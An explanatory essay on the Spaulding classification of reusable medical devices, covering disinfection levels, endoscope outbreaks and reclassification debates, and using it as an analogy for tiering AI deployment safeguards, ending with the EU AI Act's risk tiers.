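# The Spaulding classification of medical devices as a model for tiering AI deployment safeguards

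## What does the Spaulding classification sort, and why does contact decide the treatment?

Hospitals use the Spaulding classification to decide how thoroughly to treat a reusable medical item between patients. It sorts items into three categories by the tissue they touch and sets a minimum treatment for each. A critical item enters sterile tissue or the bloodstream, a semicritical item touches broken skin or mucous membrane (such as the moist lining of the airways and gut), and a noncritical item touches only intact skin. The classification is named after the American microbiologist Earle H. Spaulding. *Striking a balance*, a review of single-use surgical equipment, reports that international guidelines on disinfection and sterilization still rest on it.

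A scalpel cuts into tissue where no microbes normally live, so the hospital sterilizes it, which means killing every microbe on it. A colonoscope is a long flexible tube with a camera that a doctor guides through the bowel. It touches mucous membrane, so it needs at least high-level disinfection, which kills all microbes except large numbers of bacterial spores. A blood pressure cuff goes around the arm. Staff wipe it with a low-level disinfectant, which kills ordinary bacteria but not hardier microbes, and they don't have to do this after every patient.

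A colonoscope gets weaker treatment than a scalpel, even though it comes out of the bowel covered in bacteria and is much harder to clean, because the treatment depends on where the item goes next. The biopsy forceps that a doctor passes down the same colonoscope cut through the bowel lining, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in its *Recommendations for Disinfection and Sterilization in Healthcare Facilities* (2008), tells hospitals to sterilize the forceps between patients but asks only for high-level disinfection of the colonoscope.

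Lawmakers, government departments and AI companies also sort AI systems into tiers, and all systems in a tier must meet the same minimum safeguards. Some sort by use, some by what a model can do, and some by what a system can reach. Whether any of these criteria could work for AI as tissue contact does for instruments depends on why tissue contact works, which takes a little microbiology to explain.

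### The categories and their treatments

Hospitals clean a device and then disinfect or sterilize it, a sequence they call reprocessing. Cleaning physically removes soil, usually with water and detergent, and takes microbes off the device without necessarily killing them. It comes first because, as CDC explained in *Disinfection and Sterilization of Patient-Care Equipment, 1985* (1985), blood and protein can hold high concentrations of microbes, shield them from the treatment, and inactivate the chemical meant to kill them.

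The examples in the table below come from CDC's *A Rational Approach to Disinfection and Sterilization* (2008). The last column follows *Disinfection, sterilization, and antisepsis*, an overview by Rutala and Weber, hospital epidemiologists at the University of North Carolina.

| Category | What the item touches | Examples | Minimum treatment after cleaning | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
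| Critical | Sterile tissue or the bloodstream | Surgical instruments, cardiac catheters, implants | Sterilization | Nothing, prions apart |
| Semicritical | Mucous membrane or broken skin | Many endoscopes, laryngoscope blades, anesthesia equipment | High-level disinfection | Bacterial spores, if there were many |
| Noncritical | Intact skin only | Blood pressure cuffs, crutches, bedpans | Low-level disinfection | Spores, mycobacteria, some fungi and viruses |

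The treatments are minimums, and hospitals often exceed them. Steam is the cheapest and most effective way to sterilize, so CDC observed in 1985 that sterilizing a semicritical item that can stand the heat often costs less than disinfecting it. The semicritical category therefore matters most for items that heat would ruin, such as flexible endoscopes, which contain plastics and optics.

CDC called sterilizing everything "neither necessary nor possible". Matching treatment to a device's tier saves effort and prevents the harm that needless treatment would do. Steam destroys plastics with low melting points. Ethylene oxide gas, the usual alternative for delicate items, takes about 15 hours by Rutala and Weber's figures, and the gas is toxic, carcinogenic and flammable. Strong liquid disinfectants can also do harm. Glutaraldehyde irritates the lungs, and long soaking damages endoscopes. CDC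 tells hospitals not to use high-level disinfectants on noncritical surfaces at all.

CDC gives its rules for critical and semicritical items its top evidence grade, reserved for advice that well-designed studies strongly support. Its rule for noncritical items has a much lower grade, which requires only suggestive studies or a theoretical rationale. In 1985 CDC thought that washing with detergent might be enough for some noncritical items, but by 2008 it recommended low-level disinfection. *Current Challenges in Environmental Decontamination and Instrument Reprocessing*, a 2024 review, recommends cleaning these items and, only in some cases, also disinfecting them. It also mentions a proposal to split the category into three groups: cuffs and other things that touch a patient's skin, door handles and keyboards, and floors. These differences matter little to the patient, because CDC found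 virtually no documented risk of infection from noncritical items when staff use them as noncritical items.

The sterilization rule for the top category is also somewhat flexible. Laparoscopes and arthroscopes, which surgeons use to look inside the abdomen and the joints, enter sterile tissue, but some US hospitals gave them only high-level disinfection. CDC allows this where sterilization is not feasible, while urging hospitals to replace models that cannot withstand steam. As of 2008, CDC knew of no published outbreak from such a scope after proper cleaning and high-level disinfection. This is limited evidence of safety, because an infection after surgery has many possible sources and a hospital may never trace one to a scope. Still, it suggests that the sterilization rule includes some margin of safety and that using high-level disinfection instead does not sharply increase the risk.

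### 1939, 1957 or 1968?

Spaulding worked in the microbiology department of Temple University's medical school in Philadelphia, according to his *Chemical Versus Physical Cleansing* (1983). Writers disagree about when he devised the scheme, and some date it to 1939. *A review of Spaulding's classification system for effective cleaning, disinfection and sterilization* (2023) dates the proposal to 1957, and *Disinfection of Neonatal Resuscitation Equipment in Low-Resource Settings* puts it in the 1960s. For the scheme, CDC cites Spaulding's chapter "Chemical disinfection of medical and surgical materials" in a 1968 textbook.

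The best-supported date for the version that hospitals now use is 1968, because CDC's guideline relies on the text from that year. The earlier dates may well mark earlier stages of the same idea, but the current literature takes them from later writers. Some of the confusion arose in 1985, when CDC credited Spaulding's "original suggestions" but cited a chapter by M. S. Favero in the 1983 edition of the same textbook, under the same chapter title. A reader who followed the citation would have found the scheme but not its first appearance.

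The Spaulding categories have stayed the same while the disinfectants used with them have changed. Between 1981 and 2008, CDC removed formaldehyde-alcohol, iodophors, 3 percent phenolics and plain alcohol from its list of high-level disinfectants, and added hydrogen peroxide and peracetic acid. The categories are based on the part of the patient's body a device touches, which does not depend on the disinfectant. The list of approved products is separate, so CDC could correct it without reclassifying any instruments.

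### Two orders that happen to match

The explanation has two halves. One concerns the body's own barriers.

The three categories follow how well the tissue that a device touches protects against infection. An instrument that reaches sterile tissue has already passed the body's outer barriers, and any microbe there, including a spore, can start an infection, so CDC reasons that the instrument must carry none. Intact mucous membrane generally resists common bacterial spores but not viruses, tubercle bacilli or many other microbes. Intact skin stops most microbes of all kinds.

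The other half concerns how hard different microbes are to kill. Bacterial spores, which are dormant cells in a tough coat, are the hardest of the ordinary microbes to kill. Next come the mycobacteria, the group that includes the tubercle bacillus, then small viruses without a fatty envelope, such as poliovirus, and then most fungi. Ordinary growing bacteria and viruses with a fatty envelope, such as HIV, die easily. A disinfectant kills more resistant microbes as it gets stronger or has more time. Low-level disinfection kills the least resistant microbes, high-level disinfection kills all of them except the spores, and sterilization kills the spores too.

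In each tier, the treatment kills the microbes that the tissue touching the device cannot stop. High-level disinfection leaves some spores alive, but mucous membrane can resist common spores. Low-level disinfection leaves mycobacteria and spores alive, but intact skin keeps them out.

The levels of treatment did not have to match the kinds of body contact. If the toughest microbes were also the ones that most readily infect the gut and airways, high-level disinfection would be useless for endoscopes, and the scheme would have only two tiers, sterilization and low-level disinfection. Chemists also recognize an intermediate level of disinfection, which kills mycobacteria but not spores. Rutala and Weber leave it out of their summary table because no device or surface specifically requires it over low-level disinfection. The CDC does report a few uses, such as bed rails that might briefly touch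 broken skin. But the intermediate level has never had its own category, because the body has no fourth kind of barrier to match it.

The match is also only approximate, which is why CDC writes of *common* spores. *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, spreads as spores that people swallow, and the gut does not stop them. In hospital units with high rates of *C. difficile*, CDC recommends spore-killing products even on surfaces that would ordinarily get the mildest treatment. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, are even harder to destroy than spores. Conventional sterilization, the treatment for the highest tier, does not readily inactivate them.

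### Counting the survivors

No one can test a claim such as "kills all microbes" without numbers, so microbiologists measure killing in log reductions. A 1-log reduction cuts the number of living microbes tenfold, a 2-log reduction cuts it a hundredfold, and a 6-log reduction leaves one in a million alive. If an item carries N microbes and a process achieves an L-log reduction, an average of N × 10⁻ᴸ microbes survive.

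CDC traditionally defines high-level disinfection as the elimination of all microbes except small numbers of spores. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears high-level disinfectants for sale, uses a definition that a laboratory can check. According to CDC, the FDA defines it as using a sterilant for less time than sterilization would take, but long enough for a 6-log (million-fold) kill of a suitable species of *Mycobacterium*. Mycobacteria were chosen mainly because they are the hardest microbes to kill after spores, rather than because of tuberculosis. A product that passes this test can therefore be trusted to kill nearly all less resistant microbes.

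Suppose, using invented counts, that cleaning leaves 10,000 (10⁴) mycobacteria on a scope. A 6-log reduction then leaves an average of 10⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01, or about one survivor per hundred scopes. If a hurried technician skips a channel and leaves 10⁸, the same disinfectant, performing as labeled, leaves about a hundred survivors on each scope. The margin of safety is the log reduction minus the log number of microbes on the item, so it is 6 − 4 = 2 logs in the first case and 6 − 8 = −2 logs in the second. Every guideline emphasizes cleaning because each log of microbes it removes adds as much to this margin as another log killed by the disinfectant.

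Sterilization aims for a far smaller number, usually a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶, meaning a one-in-a-million chance that an item still carries a living microbe. Rutala and Weber equate this with a 12-log reduction of spores, which assumes a starting load of a million spores per item. The first six logs reduce that load to an average of one spore per item. If the survivors are randomly distributed, about 63 percent of items will still have at least one. Six more logs bring the average down to 10⁻⁶. Since an item can't carry a fraction of a spore, this average means that about one item in a million is contaminated.

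The 12-log reduction for sterilization is measured on spores, while the 6-log reduction for semicritical items is measured on microbes that are easier to kill, so the real gap is wider than the million-fold difference between the figures suggests. Rutala and Weber conclude that semicritical items have a smaller margin of safety than sterilized ones, and that staff who reprocess them need training and competency tests before a new device goes into use.

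Hospitals also cannot observe a one-in-a-million failure rate. USP's *Sterilization Assurance*, a chapter from the body that sets US standards for medicines, points out that proving sterility would mean testing every unit, and the test destroys the unit. So "sterile" on a packet describes the process the item went through, not a test of the item itself. Hospitals rely on process controls, including weekly runs with test spores chosen because they are hard to kill.

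### What has to be true for three tiers to be enough

To decide how to treat a used instrument, a hospital technician needs to know only what part of the body it will touch. Many other things could affect the risk, including the last patient's illnesses, the next patient's immune system, the length of the procedure, and the shape of the instrument. The Spaulding classification can ignore nearly all of these because five conditions hold, at least roughly. Spaulding's successors rely on these conditions but don't usually list them.

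1. There is one kind of harm, infection.
2. The harm travels by one route, from the surface of the item to the tissue it touches.
3. The fact that sorts the item is visible before anyone uses it.
4. Each treatment does everything that the weaker ones do.
5. Staff treat every used item as contaminated.

The Spaulding classification needs only one scale because it considers only one kind of harm, infection. Reused instruments can hurt people in other ways, but these don't affect the sorting. For instance, disinfectant left in an endoscope can inflame the bowel, and CDC has separate instructions on rinsing to prevent it. If the classification included such harms, an instrument might rank high for infection and low for chemical injury, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

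The single route is a simplification even in a hospital. A bed rail touches only intact skin, but nurses touch the rail and then touch patients. CDC notes, as do Rutala and Weber, that noncritical surfaces can spread infection through contaminated hands. CDC's response is extra cleaning of the surfaces people touch most, without changing the categories. Endoscopes that pass through the gut into the normally sterile bile duct are a harder case. Their use has led to outbreaks and to calls for a new definition of "critical".

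A technician who never sees the patient can apply the rule because the type of instrument usually shows where in the body it goes. Some devices are still hard to classify, and CDC's own guideline is inconsistent about cystoscopes, which doctors pass up the urethra into the bladder. Its explanatory chapter lists them as semicritical, but its recommendations group them with arthroscopes and laparoscopes as scopes that pass through normally sterile tissue and should be sterilized where feasible. The ultrasound probes that guide a needle through the skin are harder to classify. The probe rests on the skin, which suggests it is noncritical, but it may touch the needle or the wound the needle makes. Groups that write guidelines for these probes have disagreed about what counts as contact. *Ultrasound transducer disinfection for percutaneous procedures* compared their guidelines and found that they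 had applied Spaulding's scheme to the same device and reached different classes. It concluded that the scheme reproduces poorly for this purpose, though it also attributed the differences to the lack of good evidence on infections and to the way some groups had modified the categories.

Each higher level of treatment includes the lower ones. This is easiest to see with liquid chemicals, where the levels are often the same product used for different lengths of time. Rutala and Weber report that glutaraldehyde at a strength above 2 percent achieves high-level disinfection in 20 to 90 minutes at room temperature and sterilization in about 10 hours. For 7.5 percent hydrogen peroxide, the times are 30 minutes and 6 hours. An item soaked long enough to be sterilized has therefore also had high-level disinfection. If hospital staff can't tell which category an item belongs to, or if it has two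 uses, they can safely give it the higher treatment. Misclassifying upward wastes time and money and sometimes ruins the instrument, but it doesn't leave the patient less protected. If the higher treatments didn't include the lower ones, a wrong guess in either direction could be dangerous, and a single ranking of tiers would make no sense, since the highest treatment might lack some protection that the lowest provided.

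The assumption of contamination matters more than any of the others, and people outside the field tend to miss it. Hospitals sterilize a scalpel before every use, and CDC does not ask them to find out first whether the last patient had hepatitis. CDC's 1985 guideline also did not recommend routine sampling of disinfected breathing equipment to see whether anything had survived. Assuming contamination is easy and protects against infections nobody knew about. The assumption is relaxed only in the lowest tier, where staff may disinfect a blood pressure cuff once a day or once a week unless it is visibly dirty. Even in that tier, staff must disinfect equipment before another patient uses it if the last patient was under contact precautions, the measures for someone known or suspected to carry an infection that spreads by touch.

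### Hazard and exposure

Risk analysts would describe that last assumption in terms of hazard and exposure. A hazard is the harm a thing could do if it reached something vulnerable. Exposure is how far the hazard can reach, how often, and whom it can reach. A vial of anthrax spores in a locked freezer is a great hazard with little exposure, while a cold virus on a door handle is a small hazard with a lot of exposure.

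The hazard on a used instrument is whatever microbes the last patient left, and it varies enormously between patients. Instead of trying to measure that variation, the hospital treats every item as contaminated and assumes the same pessimistic level of hazard for all of them. That leaves only exposure to sort by, and tissue contact is a measure of exposure. Prions are an exception because their hazard is so far outside the usual range that this assumption doesn't cover it, so the hospital also has to consider which patient the instrument was used on.

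The corresponding unit in AI is a deployment, meaning a model put to a particular use with particular users, tools and permissions. One model might suggest recipes on a supermarket's website and also, with different permissions, approve refunds from its bank account. Those are two deployments, much as placing a probe on the skin and placing it in an open abdomen are two uses that require different treatment of the probe. A safeguard corresponds to disinfection and is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a deployment, such as testing, access limits, filters, monitoring or human review. The closest equivalent to tissue contact is the data the deployed system can read, the output it can give people, the changes it can make in the world, and whether anyone can undo the effects.

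The five conditions are harder to apply to AI. AI systems can do several kinds of harm, from wrongly refusing a loan to helping with a cyberattack, and much of it would happen through a person who reads the output and acts on it. Models also differ in capability, so a regulator who sorted by contact alone would have to assume the worst of every model, as hospitals do of every scalpel, and would need safeguards light enough to make that practical. A long soak in disinfectant kills everything a short one does, but it is unclear whether AI safeguards nest in this way, because a human reviewer and an automatic filter may each miss harms the other would catch. Which conditions hold for AI deployments, and how much is lost where one fails, has to be settled case by case. Medicine offers some guidance on how much is lost, because hospitals have had to find out what happens when an instrument doesn't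 meet the conditions.

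## Where has sorting by tissue contact failed?

Most failures have come from the middle tier, semicritical items, which touch mucous membrane or broken skin and get high-level disinfection. In *Reprocessing semicritical items*, Rutala and Weber attribute nearly all infections from reprocessed instruments to this tier. Critical items, which enter sterile tissue, rarely cause infections. The table shows the published outbreaks that Rutala and Weber found.

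| Semicritical device | Published outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Gut endoscopes and bronchoscopes (scopes for the airways) | More than 130 |
| Cystoscopes and other urological scopes | 8 |
| Heart ultrasound probes passed down the gullet | 5 |
| Laryngoscopes | 2 |
| Tonometers, which press on the eye to measure its pressure | 2 |
| Rectal ultrasound probes for prostate biopsy | 1 |
| Vaginal probes, nasal endoscopes, hysteroscopes | 0 |

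Rutala (2025), in *Disinfection and Sterilization*, reported more than 150 outbreaks linked to endoscopes as of November 2025. Such counts are rough. Hospitals are more likely to publish an outbreak than an uneventful year, but they also miss many outbreaks because few of them follow up outpatients and a patient can carry a bacterium long before falling ill. Endoscopes are also heavily used, with about 18 million gut procedures a year in the United States.

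Even so, some devices in this tier have no recorded outbreaks and others have more than a hundred, although all get the same minimum treatment because they touch the same class of tissue. Rutala and Weber attribute the difference to how many microbes a device picks up and how hard it is to clean. After a procedure, the channels of a gut endoscope hold between ten million and ten billion microbes. The nose and bladder contain far fewer. The Spaulding classification doesn't account for how dirty an item is, because staff assume that every used item is contaminated. That assumption protects patients only if the treatment can cope with the dirtiest item in the tier, and for endoscopes it barely can.

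### The margin of safety for a gut endoscope

Rutala and Weber give a range for each quantity in the margin of safety, and pairing the extremes gives the worst and best cases.

| | Worst case (logs) | Best case (logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes on the used endoscope | 10 | 7 |
| Removed by cleaning | 2 | 6 |
| Killed by high-level disinfection | 4 | 6 |
| Total reduction | 6 | 12 |
| Margin of safety | −4 | +5 |

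In the worst case, 10,000 microbes remain on the endoscope when it goes into the next patient. In the best case, an average of one microbe survives per 100,000 endoscopes. The midpoints of the ranges are a load of 8.5 logs and a reduction of 9 logs. That margin of half a log leaves about one surviving microbe for every three endoscopes.

The calculation is crude. The load consists of gut bacteria, but laboratories measure the disinfectant's kill on mycobacteria, which are harder to destroy. The real margin against gut bacteria should therefore be better than the table shows, provided the disinfectant reaches every surface. On surfaces it misses, the kill may be close to zero, and the table overstates the margin.

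Rutala and Weber give a margin of 17 logs for surgical instruments. Sterilization accounts for 12, and they don't itemize the other 5, but measurements of used instruments suggest where they come from. CDC's *Bioburden of Surgical Devices* (2008) describes a study in which 82 percent of instruments carried fewer than 100 microbes after an operation, and none carried more than 100 after a machine wash. If the starting load is 100 microbes, or 2 logs, a margin of 17 implies that cleaning is counted as removing 7 logs, since 7 + 12 − 2 = 17. Those 7 logs can only be what a washer could remove, because an instrument that carries a hundred microbes doesn't have ten million to remove. Even if cleaning is not counted, the margin is 12 − 2 = 10 logs, measured on spores.

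The difference in contamination before cleaning matters about as much as the difference in treatment. Alfa (2019), in *Medical instrument reprocessing*, compared the highest levels that researchers had found. Surgical instruments had up to 1.7 logs of bacteria per square centimeter and flexible endoscopes up to 7.0, a gap of about 200,000-fold. The surgical instruments were bloodier, with some 20 times as much protein on them. Spaulding's rule gives the weaker treatment to the endoscopes, which carry more bacteria, and this is defensible only as long as the mucous membrane can deal with the bacteria that survive.

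### Outbreaks without a mistake

For decades, investigators could usually attribute an endoscope outbreak to a staff error, such as skipping a cleaning step, using the wrong disinfectant or putting a scope away wet. In one urology outbreak, staff had been cleaning and disinfecting cystoscopes incorrectly for more than ten years. Errors are easy to make because the manufacturer's instructions for an endoscope can run to more than 100 pages. *What's new in reprocessing endoscopes* (Rutala, Kanamori and colleagues, 2019) cites an observational study in which staff who cleaned endoscopes by hand completed every step only 1.4 percent of the time.

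The duodenoscope outbreaks were harder to explain this way. A duodenoscope is a side-viewing endoscope that a doctor passes through the mouth and stomach to where the bile duct opens into the gut. The doctor pushes fine instruments through it to clear a gallstone or open a blocked duct, a procedure called endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography (ERCP). Rutala and Weber counted at least 25 outbreaks of multidrug-resistant bacteria that duodenoscopes caused between 2012 and the spring of 2015, in which at least 250 patients fell ill. The best known was at the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center, where two patients died, according to RAPS's *Duodenoscope makers called on to study reprocessing*.

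In at least nine outbreaks from 2010 onward, investigators found that hospital staff had followed both the manufacturer's instructions and professional guidelines when reprocessing duodenoscopes. The FDA also confirmed that infections occurred even when users followed the instructions. The nine outbreaks ranged from 2 to 39 patients, and in several the bacteria spread to people who had never had an endoscopy.

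A finding of "no breach" doesn't rule out an earlier breach, since investigators arrive after the event and people work more carefully when watched. Investigators found a contaminated scope in only five of the nine outbreaks, although genetic tests linked the cases in eight. In one hospital, the manufacturer examined the scope and found critical defects that the staff had missed. But a defect that staff can't see is a problem with the device, and more diligent cleaning wouldn't have fixed it.

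The main suspected cause is the elevator, a small lever at the tip of the duodenoscope that angles instruments toward the bile duct. In *Medical Device Sterilization and Reprocessing in the Era of Multidrug-Resistant (MDR) Bacteria*, Josephs-Spaulding and Singh (2021) write that the elevator and the interconnecting channels make the scope useful but also hard to clean. Bacteria can lodge around the elevator, out of reach of brushes and disinfectant. If they stay there, they can form a biofilm, a layer of microbes encased in protective slime, which tolerates disinfectants better than loose cells do.

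A randomized trial found that disinfecting the scopes twice didn't reduce the share that grew bacteria, although a second round should add another 4 to 6 logs and raise even the worst case from −4 to zero or better. The elevator was contaminated more often than the channels. The second round probably missed the same surfaces as the first, and the log reduction on a disinfectant's label applies only to surfaces the liquid touches.

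The bacteria's resistance to antibiotics probably did little to help them survive, since ordinary disinfectants kill them, but it did make the outbreaks visible. Rutala and colleagues point out that doctors noticed a rare resistance gene in several patients and looked for a common source, whereas nobody would have investigated a few infections with ordinary *E. coli*. Other endoscopes may have been passing on ordinary gut bacteria for years.

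### Secondary contact

A duodenoscope stays in the gut, so it is semicritical by Spaulding's rule. But the instruments that pass through it enter the bile duct, which is normally sterile, and can carry bacteria there from the scope. The scope then has secondary contact with sterile tissue, meaning contact through an intermediate site or object.

*Flexible Endoscopy reprocessing*, a guideline from WFHSS, an international federation of sterilization specialists, points out that ERCP did not exist when Spaulding proposed his scheme. Specialists agree that the instruments that cross the mucous membrane are critical, but disagree about whether the endoscope that carries them is. WFHSS advises hospitals to treat the endoscope as critical too, partly to encourage manufacturers and hospitals to find better methods.

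In May 2015 an FDA advisory panel agreed unanimously that duodenoscopes cleaned and disinfected as recommended did not offer "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", as The Hospitalist (2015) reported. A majority also wanted to reclassify them from semicritical to critical, according to Devine, a consultant who summarized the panel's answers. About two-thirds favored better cleaning followed by sterilization, according to Citeline's *FDA Advisors Call For New Cleaning Methods, Sterilization For Duodenoscopes*. Nobody could simply withdraw the scopes, because ERCP saves lives. Infection Control Today's *FDA Panel Acknowledges Safety Risk with Duodenoscope Reprocessing* (2015) noted that the panel thought the procedure's benefits far outweighed the risks.

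Rutala and Weber proposed redefining a critical item as one that "directly or secondarily" enters normally sterile tissue or the bloodstream. Duodenoscopes, bronchoscopes and cystoscopes would then become critical. Rutala and colleagues would include colonoscopes too, because in a study of almost 1.6 million patients, doctors took a biopsy or otherwise broke the bowel lining in 59 percent of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. The middle tier would lose most of the devices that have caused its outbreaks and keep mostly those with good records, such as vaginal probes.

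A contact rule for AI would have the same problem. An AI deployment makes secondary contact when it causes harm through a person or another system, for instance when an engineer runs faulty code that a chatbot wrote. A rule that ignored secondary contact would miss much of the harm, but one that counted every case could put nearly any useful chatbot in the top tier.

### The case for keeping disinfection

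Three months after the panel met, FDA (2015) gave hospitals a list of extra measures for duodenoscopes. It left the choice to them, acknowledging that some lacked the staff or equipment to carry the measures out. In a later survey of 249 US endoscopy centers, 63 percent said they were disinfecting their duodenoscopes twice, which made no difference in the randomized trial.

There were practical reasons for not requiring sterilization. Steam would ruin most flexible endoscopes, and the low-temperature alternatives are slow or work only with certain models. A hospital that sterilizes its scopes waits longer to get each one back, so it has to buy more or treat fewer patients. Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be, at least by Rutala and colleagues' figures. They put a disposable bronchoscope at $170 and a disposable gut endoscope at about $225, while disinfecting a reusable scope costs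 $114 to $281 each time.

Defenders of disinfection can also point out that infections seem to be rare. The FDA had reports of at least 135 suspected transmissions by duodenoscope in 2013 and 2014, according to FDAnews' *Duodenoscope Superbug Cases May Be Due to Human Factors, Panel Says*. American doctors performed about 228,000 biliary endoscopies in 2009. If they performed as many in each of those two years, and all the reports were American, there was about one reported case for every 3,400 procedures. The true rate is probably higher, perhaps much higher, because hospitals miss many infections. But the FDA has required sterilization with less evidence of harm. In 1992 it did so for dental handpieces, the drills that dentists use, when nobody had documented an infection from one.

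Sterilization would help a great deal in theory. With 12 logs of killing instead of 4, the worst case for a gut endoscope changes from −4 to 2 + 12 − 10 = +4. This again assumes that the sterilant reaches the microbes, and reclassifying a scope doesn't make it easier to clean. Rutala's own laboratory work found that low-temperature sterilizers sometimes failed when salt and serum were present, as they would be after poor cleaning. In tests of a newer hydrogen peroxide sterilizer on soiled wires inside a duodenoscope's elevator channel, no spores survived at loads of 6.2 logs or less, but a few survived at 6.5 logs or more.

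A direct comparison appears to favor keeping disinfection. In *A comparative assessment of contamination rates in gastrointestinal endoscope reprocessing*, Chantarojanasiri, Rungrueangmaitree and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 752 cleaned endoscopes at a Bangkok hospital to sterilization or high-level disinfection, then tried to grow bacteria from them. Bacteria grew from 5.9 percent of the sterilized scopes and 7.2 percent of the disinfected ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.460).

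The problem is what the hospital counted as sterilization. Both groups of scopes soaked in the same peracetic acid, at 850 parts per million and room temperature, for 10 minutes in the sterilization group and 5 minutes in the other. Rutala and Weber list peracetic acid as a sterilant at 0.2 percent or more, over twice that concentration, for 12 minutes at 50 to 56°C. *Bacillus cereus*, a spore-forming bacterium, grew from three scopes in the sterilization group. The trial also excluded any scope that failed a cleanliness test after manual cleaning, although the stronger treatment should matter most for those scopes. The trial shows that five more minutes in a weak solution makes little difference, but it provides almost no evidence about true sterilization.

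The evidence on stronger methods is mixed. Chantarojanasiri and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found contamination in about 16 percent of duodenoscopes after one round of disinfection and about 9 percent after either a second round or ethylene oxide gas. Randomized trials, however, have mostly found no difference.

In 2025, a group of US professional societies published *Multisociety guidance for sterilization and high-level disinfection* (Shenoy, Weber and colleagues). It keeps Spaulding's three categories and does not add secondary contact to the definition of "critical". Instead, it advises hospitals to start planning a switch to sterilization for the semicritical devices most likely to spread infection, once a method has proved effective in clinical use and the manufacturer's instructions include it. In the meantime, it recommends duodenoscopes with disposable parts. In one randomized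 trial, 3.8 percent of duodenoscopes with a disposable elevator cap were contaminated after disinfection, compared with 11.2 percent of standard ones.

This is a sensible compromise, since it lets a device's record justify stronger treatment without misstating which tissue the device touches. Adopting it means accepting that contact alone is no longer enough to choose the treatment. The FDA has been moving in the same direction one device at a time. According to Rutala, in 2021 it recommended sterilizing bronchoscopes where feasible, and in 2022 it ruled out high-level disinfection for certain urological scopes.

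Many of the arguments for sterilization come from people with commercial ties. In their 2019 papers, Rutala disclosed consulting for Advanced Sterilization Products, which sells sterilizers, and Weber for Germitec, which makes a disinfection system for ultrasound probes. Clorox Healthcare, Sealed Air and Tru-D helped pay to publish the paper that set out the new definition, but had no say in its content. Rutala now lists ties to PDI, Kinnos and Ideate Medical, and he recused himself from the vote on sterilization in the 2025 guidance. These ties are a reason for caution about claims that hospitals urgently need new equipment. They cast less doubt on the evidence that disinfection was failing, because the FDA's panelists had nothing to disclose and reached that conclusion unanimously.

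### Prions

The scheme has no tier above sterilization for devices that need stronger treatment. Prions, the proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, can survive ordinary sterilization. A sterilizer's 12-log reduction measures how many spores it kills, and prions aren't alive, so the figure gives little idea of how much infectious protein is left.

Hospitals deal with prions by not assuming that all used instruments are equally dangerous. Shenoy and colleagues say that staff don't need to separate instruments for infection control unless prion contamination is known or suspected, and they refer hospitals to specialized guidelines for those cases. This approach can miss a patient who carries the disease before anyone suspects it, but it is workable because prion disease is so rare. A contact rule for AI would probably need a similar exception for models with unusually dangerous abilities,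 and it would also depend on somebody recognizing those abilities.

### Shared equipment in the lowest tier

A trial in an Australian hospital casts doubt on the long-held view among infection specialists that noncritical items pose virtually no documented risk as long as they touch only intact skin. *Investigating the effect of enhanced cleaning and disinfection of shared medical equipment* (Browne, White and Russo, 2024, *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*) tested whether cleaning such items more thoroughly would prevent infections.

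All ten wards in the trial began with their usual cleaning. Every six weeks two more wards, in random order, got an extra three hours of cleaning each weekday, until all ten had it. The cleaners concentrated on shared equipment, such as wheelchairs, blood pressure monitors, infusion pumps and commodes. Every two weeks, the researchers counted the patients on the wards who had a hospital-acquired infection.

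There were 433 infections among 2,497 patients before the change (17.3 percent) and 301 among 2,508 afterward (12.0 percent). In this design the extra cleaning always comes later, so a general decline in infections over the year could be mistaken for an effect of cleaning. The adjusted results are therefore a better estimate of that effect. They show a relative fall of 34.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 17.5 to 50.3 percent) and an absolute fall of 5.2 percentage points. Rutala reports a drop from 14.9 to 9.8 percent, which is consistent with the adjusted results but not the raw ones.

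That is a large effect for wiping down equipment such as wheelchairs, and it comes from one hospital. The researchers invited five and chose the first to respond. In *Economic Evaluation of Enhanced Cleaning and Disinfection of Shared Medical Equipment*, Brain, Sivapragasam and colleagues (2025) estimated that the program avoided about 30 infections and saved A$642,010 per 1,000 patients. Because the effect was so large, they repeated the analysis with half the effect and found that the program still saved money. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial. GAMA Healthcare, which makes the wipes, now uses the result in its marketing.

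The trial is compatible with the old claim about documented risk. Documenting that an object infected someone requires tracing the infection back to it, and hardly anyone could trace a case of pneumonia to a particular infusion pump. The pump may never have touched the patient's airway, since a nurse's hands can carry bacteria from one to the other. The researchers counted all infections on a ward, so they could detect an effect without tracing any of them. But they couldn't tell which equipment was responsible, or how much of the benefit came from the training and audits that went with the cleaning.

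The result also doesn't show that the equipment was in the wrong tier. Hospitals were already supposed to clean and disinfect these items, and at this hospital the job belonged to clinical staff, who had plenty of other work. Without moving any equipment to a higher tier, the hospital gave the work to 21 dedicated cleaners and checked whether they had done it. Audits found 24.3 percent of the equipment clean before the change and 65.6 percent afterward, according to SHEA's *Is Enhanced CLEEN-ing Really Worth It?*.

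## How does the EU AI Act sort systems by use, and do classifiers agree?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what they are used for. It imposes much heavier duties for a system that screens job applicants than for one that recommends films, even if both run on the same model. A company that sells AI in Europe therefore needs to know what its customers are supposed to use the system for, just as a hospital technician needs to know where in the body an instrument will go next.

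The Act has four tiers.

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine banned practices, such as social scoring | No sale or use, with a few exceptions | February 2025; the ninth ban from December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk | A safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use in one of eight fields | Duties on testing, records, human oversight and more | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for products |
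| Transparency | Talking to people, or generating text, images, audio or video | Telling people about the AI, or marking its output | August 2, 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No special duties | |

The count of nine comes from the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The transparency duties are meant to help people recognize when they are dealing with an AI, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). Even the bottom tier has one light duty, because every company that provides or uses AI must do something to support its staff's understanding of it. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models and sorts them partly by how much computing power went into training them.

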